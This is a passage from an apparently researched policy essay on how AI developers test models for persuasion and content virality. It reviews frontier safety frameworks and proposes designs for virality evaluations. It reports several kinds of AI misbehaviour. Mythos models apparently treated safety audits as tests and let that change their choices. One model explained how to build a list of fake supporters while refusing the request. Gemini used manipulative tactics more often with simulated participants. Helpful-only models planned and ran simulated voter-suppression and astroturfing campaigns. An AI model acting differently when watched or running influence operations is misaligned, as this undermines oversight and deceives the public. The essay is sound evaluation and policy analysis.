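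Google DeepMind's nine studies also tested Gemini 3 Pro, but they would not have revealed this. King says that the studies did not cover safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately. Together, the two sets of results are more worrying than either alone, because they suggest that the model could change some people's minds and seldom refused to try.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval explicitly instructs the model to persuade, so it can't detect a model that slowly wins a user's trust to pursue its own goal. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing the human-control category. Results on extreme topics also may not predict everyday misuse. The operators that Anthropic caught mostly wanted tweets, news articles and translations, and many such requests look like ordinary work.

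Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests closer to this kind of misuse. The company gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, which followed the steps a real influence operation might take, the rates fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

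Longer conversations can reveal failures that single requests miss. One example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A user asked several times, in different ways, for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing, but while explaining why, it described how someone could put such a list together. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

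Refusal tests may also overstate how often a model refuses in real use, if it behaves better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on this. In 43% of the transcripts from a general safety audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These were not persuasion tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how such awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the size of any bias in refusal rates is unknown.

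### OpenAI's earlier tests

OpenAI tested persuasion before these studies, and Kowal and colleagues describe three of its tests. In ChangeMyView, people rated how persuasive written arguments were. In the other two, one model tried to get another to donate money (MakeMePay) or say a particular keyword (MakeMeSay).

The two tests between models were easy to repeat and score, since scoring only required checking whether the target model paid or said the word. But a high score could mean either that the persuader was skilled or that the target was easy to persuade. Different things may also persuade a language model than would persuade a person. ChangeMyView used human judges, but someone can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their mind, and the arguments weren't tailored to the person reading them.

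In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its risk tests to decisions about releasing models. After that, its persuasion tests had no formal role in those decisions.

### Running a whole campaign

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes a different kind of test, which measures whether a model can run an influence operation from start to finish. The model worked as an agent with tools for using simulated social media platforms. It faced obstacles including content moderation and opponents who pushed back against the campaign.

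In the first of two scenarios, a user told the model to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate through astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous activity of ordinary people). In the second, the user told it to find divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture.

Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share of them that a model met. Anthropic tested helpful-only models, versions with little training to refuse, to measure what the models could do. Mythos Preview scored 59.5% on voter suppression and 42.1% on polarisation, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the earlier Opus 4.6. On average, Mythos Preview met about four more criteria in the first scenario and six more in the second.

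Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would still need a person to direct most steps of an operation. Outside testers got similar results. The version Anthropic gave its partners, which had full safety training, scored close to 0% because it generally refused the task at the outset.

Later that month, Anthropic wrote that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had "completed more than half the tasks" without safeguards. Mythos Preview averaged 50.8% over the two scenarios. Meeting half the criteria doesn't mean a model can run half a campaign. A model that does everything well except replace banned accounts may score highly and still lose its whole network in the first week. But a human operator could do that one job and leave the rest to the model. The test didn't compare operators working with and without a model, so it can't show how much a model would help them.

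The fully trained model's near-zero score is reassuring about users who openly ask for a voter suppression campaign, but less informative about users who ask for one piece of work at a time, as some of the operators Anthropic caught did.

### A harder test reaches its ceiling

By July, Anthropic had rebuilt the test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the changes. To open an account, the model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address. It could read replies to its posts, and the operator could change the campaign's objective halfway through. Harder levels required more fake personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, up from three, and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

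| Helpful-only model | Version of the test | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | April, share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | July, points out of 32 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | July, points out of 32 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | July, points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
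| Opus 5 | July, points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | July, points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because both the tasks and the scoring changed. Converting Opus 5's 23.5 points to 73% therefore wouldn't show that it was far better than Mythos Preview. The relative difficulty of the scenarios also changed. All three models in the April card did better on voter suppression, but three of the five models on the July version did better on polarisation.

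Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum on 1 September, less than six weeks after Anthropic published the new version. This put it in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the level at which a model can run deceptive operations with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, for two reasons.

One was that the model had reached the test's ceiling, so the test could no longer clearly distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Scores slightly below the ceiling are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had judged Opus 5 to be well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, but it scored only 2.5 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on polarisation.

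The other reason was that Claude models played the people the campaign was trying to influence. Tier 2 also requires a model to win people's trust and change their beliefs for a long time, and only tests with real people can show whether it does. There is some evidence that models behave differently with simulated people. In conversations generated by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than it had with real ones.

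Both objections are reasonable, but they apply more strongly to high scores than to low ones. Anthropic had used simulated targets all along, including when it concluded that earlier models fell short. Results with simulated people may not carry over to real ones, so those low scores aren't firm proof that the earlier models couldn't influence real people. Low scores are still somewhat more informative than high ones, because a model that can't keep its accounts running in a simulation would probably struggle on a real platform too.

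The test was still in use that autumn. On 22 September Anthropic reported that a helpful-only Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 5 at planning and running the simulated operation, and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

A model that did well on this test might still have very little influence. A covert operation has to open accounts, post on schedule and recover from bans, but even a large network of fake accounts can fail to attract an audience, as the one aimed at Malaysia apparently did.

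### What the tests leave out

The table shows what each test measures, with a dash where it measures nothing.

| Test | Willingness | Persuasion effect | Campaign execution | Forecasting skill | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's nine studies | Use of manipulative tactics | On real people | – | – | – |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Attempts and refusals | – | – | – | – |
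| Anthropic's election tests | Refusals and other responses | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView | – | Ratings by people | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | – | On another model | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's influence campaigns | Refusals by the trained model | On simulated people | In a simulation | – | – |

The last two columns are empty. Anthropic's simulated platforms report how well posts perform, but the simulation generates those figures, so they aren't evidence of how far the posts would spread among real users. None of the tests requires a model to predict which of several real posts or headlines did best, although researchers could check such predictions against archives like Upworthy's.

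## Whether virality and persuasion should be a dangerous-capability category

A dangerous-capability category is meant to make test results matter more by committing the developer in advance to act on them. The developer describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, sets a level at which it becomes dangerous, tests new models against that level, and holds back or safeguards any model that reaches it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do this for biological weapons. Their rules on persuasion vary more, and none of them has a separate category for making content spread.

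### What the current rules cover

OpenAI initially defined persuasion risk broadly. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks and covered "both static and interactive model-generated content", which includes articles and videos as well as conversations. OpenAI graded the risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could make almost free to produce.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
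|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. It is hard to say how today's models would rate. AI has out-argued debate champions, so it is more persuasive than an ordinary person. But the high level describes someone who can change a whole country, and such a person usually has a large following as well as good arguments. A chatbot doesn't gain a following by winning debates. The high level therefore combines persuasiveness with reach, which need different tests.

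In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges around persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit its criteria. According to its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address these risks through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

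In May 2026, OpenAI brought the risk back under another name. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition is broad enough to cover viral posts, since it includes influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". But OpenAI sets capability tiers for the other three risks and not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

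OpenAI has since begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reason is cyber risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite to Astra, a model that was then close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that threshold, but the document still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

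Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and be likely to cause severe harm that would not happen without generative AI. Read literally, the threshold covers chatbots but not content that people share with one another, because someone who watches an AI-made video on TikTok does not interact with the model that made it. Google describes the risk area more broadly, as misuse of manipulative models that could cause large-scale harm, but its strictest safeguards depend on the threshold.

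Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one voluntary policy and one written for regulators. According to Anthropic (2026), the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law and other regulations, also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added manipulation later, because it did not list it among the risks when it announced the framework. Anthropic comes closer than Google to testing content aimed at the public, because it tests whether models can run deceptive campaigns on simulated social networks. But a policy proposal on Anthropic's website prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and omits manipulation.

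The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives manipulation the same status as weapons and cyberattacks. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the official English wording, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, is the risk that a model helps someone strategically distort what people believe or do, whether by persuading them, deceiving them or tailoring messages to them. The targets can be the public at large or a few people who make very important decisions. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't detect, but it isn't limited to them. The audience of a viral video could count as a large population.

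Signatories must test models for each of the four risks before release. They must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet the code, but the document has no tiers for manipulation. It is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives regulators might contain some. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation risk.

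### The five criteria

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: the same actor could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
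- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can practically undo it.

OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm when it dropped persuasion, but did not explain how the risk measured up against each criterion.

### Is severe harm plausible?

AI-made content could cause mass deaths by discouraging vaccination. If it put 0.5% of 100 million adults off a vaccine during an epidemic, and one in 200 of those people died as a result, there would be 2,500 deaths. The assumed 0.5-point drop is smaller than the 2.28-point drop in vaccination intentions that Allen, Watts and Rand attributed to misleading stories on Facebook.

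The main objection is that every step has to succeed. The content has to reach nearly everyone, which covert AI campaigns have rarely come close to doing, and people don't always act on their intentions. The Facebook stories also spread without help from frontier AI. But OpenAI's criterion requires only that someone can identify a path, even if it is unlikely, and persuasion meets it about as easily as cyberattacks do.

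Elections are the more common worry, but the severity of interference in them is hard to measure. Suppose a covert campaign moves 0.3% of voters from one candidate to the other and reverses a result that would have been 50.2% to 49.8%. Nobody can express that harm in deaths or dollars without first deciding which candidate would have governed better, and an AI company should not make that judgement. Deciding an election by deception is equally wrong whoever wins, but a threshold based on deaths and dollars gives that wrong no weight.

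OpenAI replies that it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention. This is a fair reason to keep a list short, but the company now also uses a much lower bar. Under the governance framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures are only examples, so other kinds of severe harm can qualify. The financial figure in the Preparedness Framework is at least 200 times higher. The difference helps explain how OpenAI could leave persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and include manipulation in the governance framework.

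Sudden harms still fit the phrase "single incident" better than spread-out ones. A forged recording that starts a run on a bank would count as one incident, but a fraud that costs 50 million people $20 each, or $1 billion in total, may not if it takes place in 50 million separate conversations. The EU code avoids this problem by setting no number. It includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and specifically mentions democratic processes.

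Without a number, though, a developer can't tell when the risk has become too great. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) criticises the code as too vague on this point. The organisation wants a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", like the one in the EU's law on online platforms, and lists specific threats such as messages that discourage people from voting, false information about voting procedures and forged election records. With threats this specific, a developer could measure severity better, for example by estimating how many voters a campaign might send to the wrong polling place and comparing that with the margin in a close election.

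### Can anyone measure it?

Persuasion is in one respect easier to measure than the risks OpenAI does track, because researchers can directly measure changes in belief in trials with consenting adults. They can't let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so OpenAI tests whether the model gives useful information about each stage of the process and can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials.

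The argument against such a category is that changing survey answers doesn't show that a model could swing an election. A model that shifts paid volunteers' answers by ten points may have no effect on voters who never open the chat. Hacking tests are closer to the real harm, because a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network can probably break into a similar real one. OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and survey trials don't do that yet.

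The gap is wider for virality, because no developer has published a test that measures real spread. A high score at predicting clicks would be a warning sign, but only weak evidence that the model could make an unknown account's posts go viral.

Poor tests are also a weak reason to stop working on a risk. A developer that stops tracking a capability because it's hard to measure has less reason to build better tests, so the capability may stay hard to measure. The EU code's introduction, by contrast, stresses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and calls on signatories to consider where current trends are leading.

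### Is it new?

Advertisers, political consultants and state propagandists were persuading people long before 2021, some with hundreds of staff. If AI only lets them do the same work a little faster, the risk isn't new. But under OpenAI's criterion, a harm also counts as new if a different kind of actor can now cause it, or if causing it has become much cheaper.

AI reduces the cost of persuasion much more for organisations that already reach millions of people than for a small group starting from nothing. At $20 an hour, human persuaders would cost about $46,000 for 10,000 conversations, compared with about $500 in computing for a chatbot. If recruiting each participant costs $5, the totals are $96,000 and $50,500, so AI cuts the bill by a little under half. For the owner of a popular chatbot, who pays nothing to recruit, it cuts the bill by 99%.

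AI can also write 300 words of relevant facts in a few seconds, which nobody could hire a person to do, so there is a good case for calling conversational persuasion a new capability.

The case for treating virality engineering as a dangerous capability is weaker, because Upworthy was already testing headlines in 2013 and AI optimisation has improved only modestly on companies' earlier methods. Fast, cheap video is a better example of what AI has made possible, since a team as small as Explosive Media's would have struggled to animate the news within minutes in 2021. But this changes how people produce content rather than how it reaches an audience.

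### Is it fast or irreversible?

Most opinions don't change overnight, and most of the effect of an AI conversation fades within months. Journalists can expose a campaign, platforms can remove it, and opponents can answer it. Google cites similar reasons, the "lower velocity" of the harm and "the viability of social defenses", but only to argue against very costly protection for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It still counts manipulation as a dangerous capability and recommends the same level of security for it as for chemical, biological and cyber risks.

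Whether a false belief fades matters little when people have to decide by a fixed date. A belief that lasts three days can still affect a vote held tomorrow, and the winner may then govern for years. Elections can sometimes be rerun. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, and the country voted again the following May. But a court needs evidence of interference, and a rerun is expensive and damages trust. The same reasoning applies to savers who empty their accounts because of a rumour, or to an official who has to decide within hours whether a warning is real.

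Slow harms may fail this criterion however serious they are. If years of fake posts left people unwilling to believe anything they read, for example, the damage would be neither sudden nor obviously permanent. The EU code treats speed and irreversibility as factors that add to a risk, but doesn't require either.

### What the criteria imply

A risk has to meet all five criteria at once, so this table applies them to specific scenarios. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

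| Scenario | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | New | Fast or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sway undecided voters days before a close election | Yes | Partly | Not in deaths or dollars | Yes | Yes |
| A forged recording spreads and starts a bank run | Yes | No | Possibly | Partly | Yes |
| A model talks an official into a disastrous decision | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Partly | Possibly |
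| AI-made posts erode public trust over many years | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |

No scenario clearly meets every criterion, so OpenAI could reasonably leave persuasion out of its tracked categories. Leaving it out of the "Research Categories", a second list introduced at the same time, is much harder to justify. That list is for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. For each one, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings where it can.

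Persuasion fits that description well. It is far easier to study than nuclear and radiological risks, which OpenAI put on the research list even though, as it explains, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. OpenAI also kept one form of persuasion in its research category for long-range autonomy, which includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". So it still considers a model's ability to manipulate people relevant when it helps with a cyberattack, but has no category for a model that manipulates the public.

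### Can monitoring replace testing?

Persuasion differs from the tracked risks in a way that supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A fraudulent charity appeal takes the same skills as an honest one and often uses nearly the same words. It is harmful because it is false, comes from a fake person or serves a hidden sponsor, and none of this may be visible in the request. A test before release can't show who will use the model or why, but a company that watches how accounts behave over time can notice a customer who runs 250 fake commenters.

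However, a capability can still qualify as a dangerous-capability category if legitimate work also uses it. OpenAI describes its tracked categories as "dual-use", because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender protect it. The bigger difference is that a developer can train a model to refuse questions about making dangerous pathogens and still offer a useful product, but a model that refused all persuasion couldn't help with advertising, fundraising or much ordinary writing. If a model crossed a persuasion threshold, the developer would instead have to restrict particular uses, such as impersonating real people or running many accounts at once, and check more carefully who its customers are.

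Many of those measures are forms of monitoring, so testing and monitoring are less opposed than OpenAI's wording suggests. A test before release can tell a company how much monitoring a new model needs. Without one, the company learns that its model is unusually good at manipulation only after somebody has used it that way. The EU code requires signatories to both test and monitor. They must also give independent evaluators access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

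Developers also can't monitor how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can't withdraw these models after release either, so the decision to publish is their last chance to prevent misuse. This is a strong argument for testing open models before release.

The same fact weakens the case for holding back other companies' models. With a good scorer, even a small open model can be very persuasive, so a propagandist refused by a leading company has alternatives. The code's safety chapter won't cover many of these alternatives because it applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes these to be models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the code's drafters expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Partnership for Democracy points out that Meta declined to sign the code.

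Google and OpenAI both allow for this problem. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can already do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it promises to stay more protective than that competitor. For manipulation, such clauses could leave a threshold with little effect, because each company can argue that its model adds only slightly to what is available. Testing would still be useful as a warning. If a new model were twice as persuasive as any before it, election authorities and platforms could prepare before open models caught up, which they usually do within months.

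Another objection is that platforms should handle this risk, since they decide what spreads. This is largely right for viral content. TikTok can limit an AI-made video's reach whichever model produced it, while the model's developer may never learn that the video exists. The objection is much less convincing for persuasion in conversation, which can take place inside the developer's own chatbot, where no social media platform can see it. Meta and the owner of X also control both their models and the ranking systems that distribute what those models write, so in their case leaving the problem to platforms means leaving it to the model's developer.

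Existing law fills only part of the gap. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI practices, even when nobody intended to manipulate. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban has a high threshold, with some highly subjective elements. The European Partnership for Democracy adds that applying it requires showing significant harm and a direct causal link to the AI system. This would be very difficult to show for a campaign that changed a few thousand votes among millions.

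### Where virality belongs

The arguments so far mostly support testing for persuasion in conversations. Virality engineering, the use of AI to make content spread further, is a separate question. Developers could give it its own category, include it under harmful manipulation, or only monitor for it.

| Choice | Before release | If a model reaches the threshold | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
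| Separate category | Its own threat model, tiers and tests | Safeguards or no release, even if the model is no more persuasive than earlier ones | Monitoring |
| Part of harmful manipulation | Tests of reach alongside tests of persuasion | Safeguards or no release, based on overall influence | Monitoring |
| Monitoring only | Nothing specific | No threshold | Detection, bans and public reports |

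A full category commits a developer to considerable work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written by a research organisation that tests AI models, shows what a developer following the EU code might promise. The developer would run short tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubled. It would carry out a full assessment before release, and repeat it at least every six months for its most capable models unless little had changed. It would also have to define each tier precisely. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical expert eight hours.

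The case for a separate virality category is that persuasion tests can miss a dangerous model. A model might write posts that are no more convincing than anyone else's but reach ten times as many people, and today's persuasion tests would not flag it.

But reach is not harmful in itself. A model that helped a health ministry's advice spread ten times further would cross the same threshold as one that did this for a forgery, and so would any good marketing tool. It is also unclear where to set the threshold. METR's cyber tier compares a model with a human expert, but even experts can't reliably make a post go viral, so there is no obvious human standard for comparison. So far, AI has shown only modest gains in clicks, with no measured gain in real sharing.

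Under the EU code, a company that moved virality out of harmful manipulation and into its own category might also face a looser rule. The code requires developers to set measurable capability tiers for four named risks, including harmful manipulation. For any other risk they identify, they may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

Including virality in the harmful manipulation category avoids these problems. A threshold based on overall influence would account for gains in either reach or persuasion. The EU's and OpenAI's definitions already allow this. Google would have to extend its threshold to cover people who see a model's output without using the model. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which covered static content from the start, is a precedent.

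The main risk of a combined category is that developers will test only persuasion, which is easier to measure, and treat the whole category as covered. They could guard against this by reporting reach and persuasion separately, even if one threshold uses both.

Monitoring alone would take the fewest resources. The case for it is stronger for virality than for persuasion, because content spreads in public, where platforms, journalists and researchers can see at least part of it. But monitoring gives no warning of a sudden improvement in capability.

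On present evidence, virality fits best within the harmful manipulation category, with tests for it serving as an early warning. Blocking a release because a model writes slightly more clickable headlines would be disproportionate. This assessment would change if a model could repeatedly multiply the reach of ordinary accounts on a real platform, because people with no audience could then gain the reach that most propagandists using AI still lack.

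## How a virality evaluation could be designed

To get early warning that a model can make content spread, a developer could run four tests, each more realistic and more expensive than the last. In a forecasting test, the model predicts which of two real posts spread further. In a generation test, it writes posts that compete with professionals' posts for real readers. In a closed-loop test, it learns from readers' reactions over several rounds. An uplift test measures how much more reach people get with the model than without it. Researchers have tried parts of these tests, but the rest, and the combination of all four, are proposals.

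| Test | Task | Baseline | Metric | Main threat to validity | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Pick which of two matched posts spread further | Experts and simple models | Accuracy above chance | The platform may have promoted one post | Matched tweets in 2014, headlines since |
| Generation | Write a harmless message so that people share it | Professional writers | Shares per view | Harmless messages may hide what a model can do with lies | Adverts and charity appeals, without onward sharing |
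| Closed loop | Improve posts over several rounds on a test network | The same model with scrambled feedback | Gain in reach per round | The test network may differ from real ones | Social media posts with simulated readers |
| Uplift | Help people reach an audience | Similar people without the model | Ratio of reach | Too few participants | Advertisers with a newer or older AI model |

### Forecasting matched posts

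People comparing posts from different accounts can often use the fame of the account or the size of the story to guess which post spread more. In *The effect of wording on message propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) removed both clues by using pairs of tweets in which one account linked to the same page in different words. To find out when such pairs make a fair comparison, they studied 632,000 pairs in which an account had posted the same words twice. If only wording mattered, both copies would get the same number of retweets. The retweet counts were closest when the account had more than 5,000 followers and posted the copies within 12 hours of each other. Their correlation was 0.85 for these pairs and 0.31 for the others.

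On 100 matched pairs, 106 people picked the more retweeted version 61.3% of the time on average. The majority answer was right for 73% of the pairs. A classifier based on wording scored 65.6% on 1,770 new pairs. In an earlier study without matching, two people scored between 74% and 81%, so matching seems to remove much of what makes the task easy.

Comparing posts by the same author can reverse a result. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that AI-written posts got fewer reactions than other posts across the whole dataset, but more than other posts by the same author.

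A current version of the test should use posts newer than the model's training data. The safest way to ensure this is to collect and lock predictions on the day the posts appear, then count the shares a week later. The Upworthy archive is larger and better controlled, with 32,487 randomised tests according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, but it ends in April 2015 and models' training data may include text about it.

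The test should also include pairs in which both versions got a similar number of shares. Tan and colleagues kept only the pairs with the largest gaps, at least ten retweets, which made it easier to identify which version was retweeted more. Twitter showed tweets chronologically at the time, but today a recommender might promote one version for reasons unrelated to its wording. Comparing shares per view would remove some of this effect.

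Evaluators also need to compare the model with simple rules. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) describes a set of 33 web page tests from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of which version of a page will win. The new version won 31 of them, so always choosing it would have been right 94% of the time. Squoosh's AI judges were unanimous on all 33, but they were right only 76% of the time and missed both wins for the old version. If posts are shown in random order, guessing scores 50%, but a rule like "choose the longer post" could still do better, since longer tweets tended to get more retweets in the 2014 study. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* offers a tougher baseline, a specialised model that also uses early replies. Here it would have to forecast without them.

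Beating experts may mean little if the experts are poor forecasters. Fifteen practitioners did no better than chance on Squoosh's web pages, though they often agreed with one another. Evaluators should therefore include people who have already forecast well on other posts in the human baseline, and score a group's majority vote as well as each person's forecasts.

The best-of-n formula can roughly indicate what score should cause concern. Suppose one standard deviation in the reach of different versions of a message is a factor of two. A scorer that picks its top-rated draft out of 100 then needs a correlation of 1/2.51, or 0.40, with log reach to double typical reach. A scorer with that correlation would pick the wider-reaching of two posts 63% of the time. Tan and colleagues' classifier scored higher than that, but on pairs with unusually large gaps in reach. The calculation also assumes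 that the scorer is as reliable on a model's drafts as on people's posts.

### Writing against professionals

In the generation test, the model and several professional writers would get the same facts about something harmless, such as a museum's free opening day. They would have equal time and submit the same number of drafts. Each consenting reader would then see one randomly chosen draft among other posts.

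*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a way to do this without a platform's help. Participants install a browser plug-in that changes what appears in their feeds and records their clicks, likes, shares and comments. They see the test post among real posts from accounts they follow. But people who agree to install a plug-in may not be typical users, and the plug-in can't affect how the platform distributes a post to anyone else.

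Sharing is another problem because it would send the test post to people who never agreed to take part. The plug-in could record each attempt to share and block it. Participants would have to know this in advance, and some might then share more freely than usual.

The test needs many different messages as well as many readers. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a model's adverts got 51.14% of clicks and human-written ones got 48.86%. Two human-written adverts differed by much more, with the one aimed at open-minded people getting 31.8% and the one aimed at anxious people getting 17.0%. Collecting more clicks on the same adverts would measure their popularity more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the model or people write better adverts in general.

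A model limited to true statements about a museum might do no better than a professional, but the same model might do much better if it could invent scandals. Researchers can't test this ethically, because they would have to spread the invented scandals. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of risk than a low score is of safety.

### How many posts a test needs

Because reach is heavy-tailed, a comparison of a few posts mostly measures luck. Suppose evaluators compare the average of log10 reach in two groups, or arms, of independent posts. The number of posts needed in each arm is about

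n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of log10 reach and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

If s is 1, one standard deviation is a tenfold difference. A doubling is a difference of log10(2), or 0.301, so detecting it requires an n of 15.68/0.301², or about 173 posts per arm. A 10% gain is a difference of only 0.0414, so detecting it requires about 9,150 posts per arm.

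| Gain in typical reach | Posts per arm if one standard deviation is a factor of ten | Posts per arm if it is a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,150 | 830 |
| 25% | 1,670 | 151 |
| 50% | 506 | 46 |
| 100% | 173 | 16 |

The last column is closer to what evaluators could expect when comparing versions of the same message from the same account, so matching saves a lot of effort. But if the same followers see both versions, one will affect the other, so the audience has to be split at random, which usually only the platform can do.

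A university team could run a field test large enough to detect a doubling, but only a platform or a large advertiser could run one large enough to detect the small gains that optimisation has achieved so far. Even with tens of thousands of advertisers, Jiang and colleagues could estimate the gain in clicks only roughly.

A small test that finds no gain is weak evidence that there is none. With 173 posts per arm, s equal to 1 and no measured difference, the 95% confidence interval extends to a gain of about 60%. A developer that reports "no significant effect" should also report the largest gain the test could not rule out.

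The estimate of 173 posts per arm to detect a doubling assumes that the posts are independent. Suppose instead that each account posts 20 times, all for the same arm, and half of the variance in log reach comes from differences between accounts. Twenty posts from one account then contain much less information than 20 posts from different accounts, so the number of posts needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. Detecting a doubling would take about 1,820 posts from 91 accounts in each arm.

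Averages of log reach also describe typical posts, so they could miss a model that produces more hits while leaving typical posts unchanged. If one post in 4,000 normally gets a cascade of 100, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 94,000 posts per arm. Few evaluators could run such a test, and publishing that many test posts would be a nuisance. It is more practical to estimate the gain in shares per view, then use a calibrated simulation to estimate how many extra hits that gain would produce.

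### Learning over several rounds

In the closed-loop test, an AI agent publishes posts on a test network, sees the results and tries again. A second copy does the same with scrambled feedback, so that the results it sees for each post belong to a different post. If both improve equally, the gain comes from writing more drafts rather than from learning what readers like. Each round's posts should also go to new readers, because an agent can learn the tastes of one small group without getting better at attracting anyone else.

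The most informative metrics are the gain in reach per round and how many rounds the gains continue. A gain of 10% a round is hard to detect at first, but ten such rounds would multiply reach by 2.6. If improvement stops after two rounds, the agent may only have corrected some obvious mistakes.

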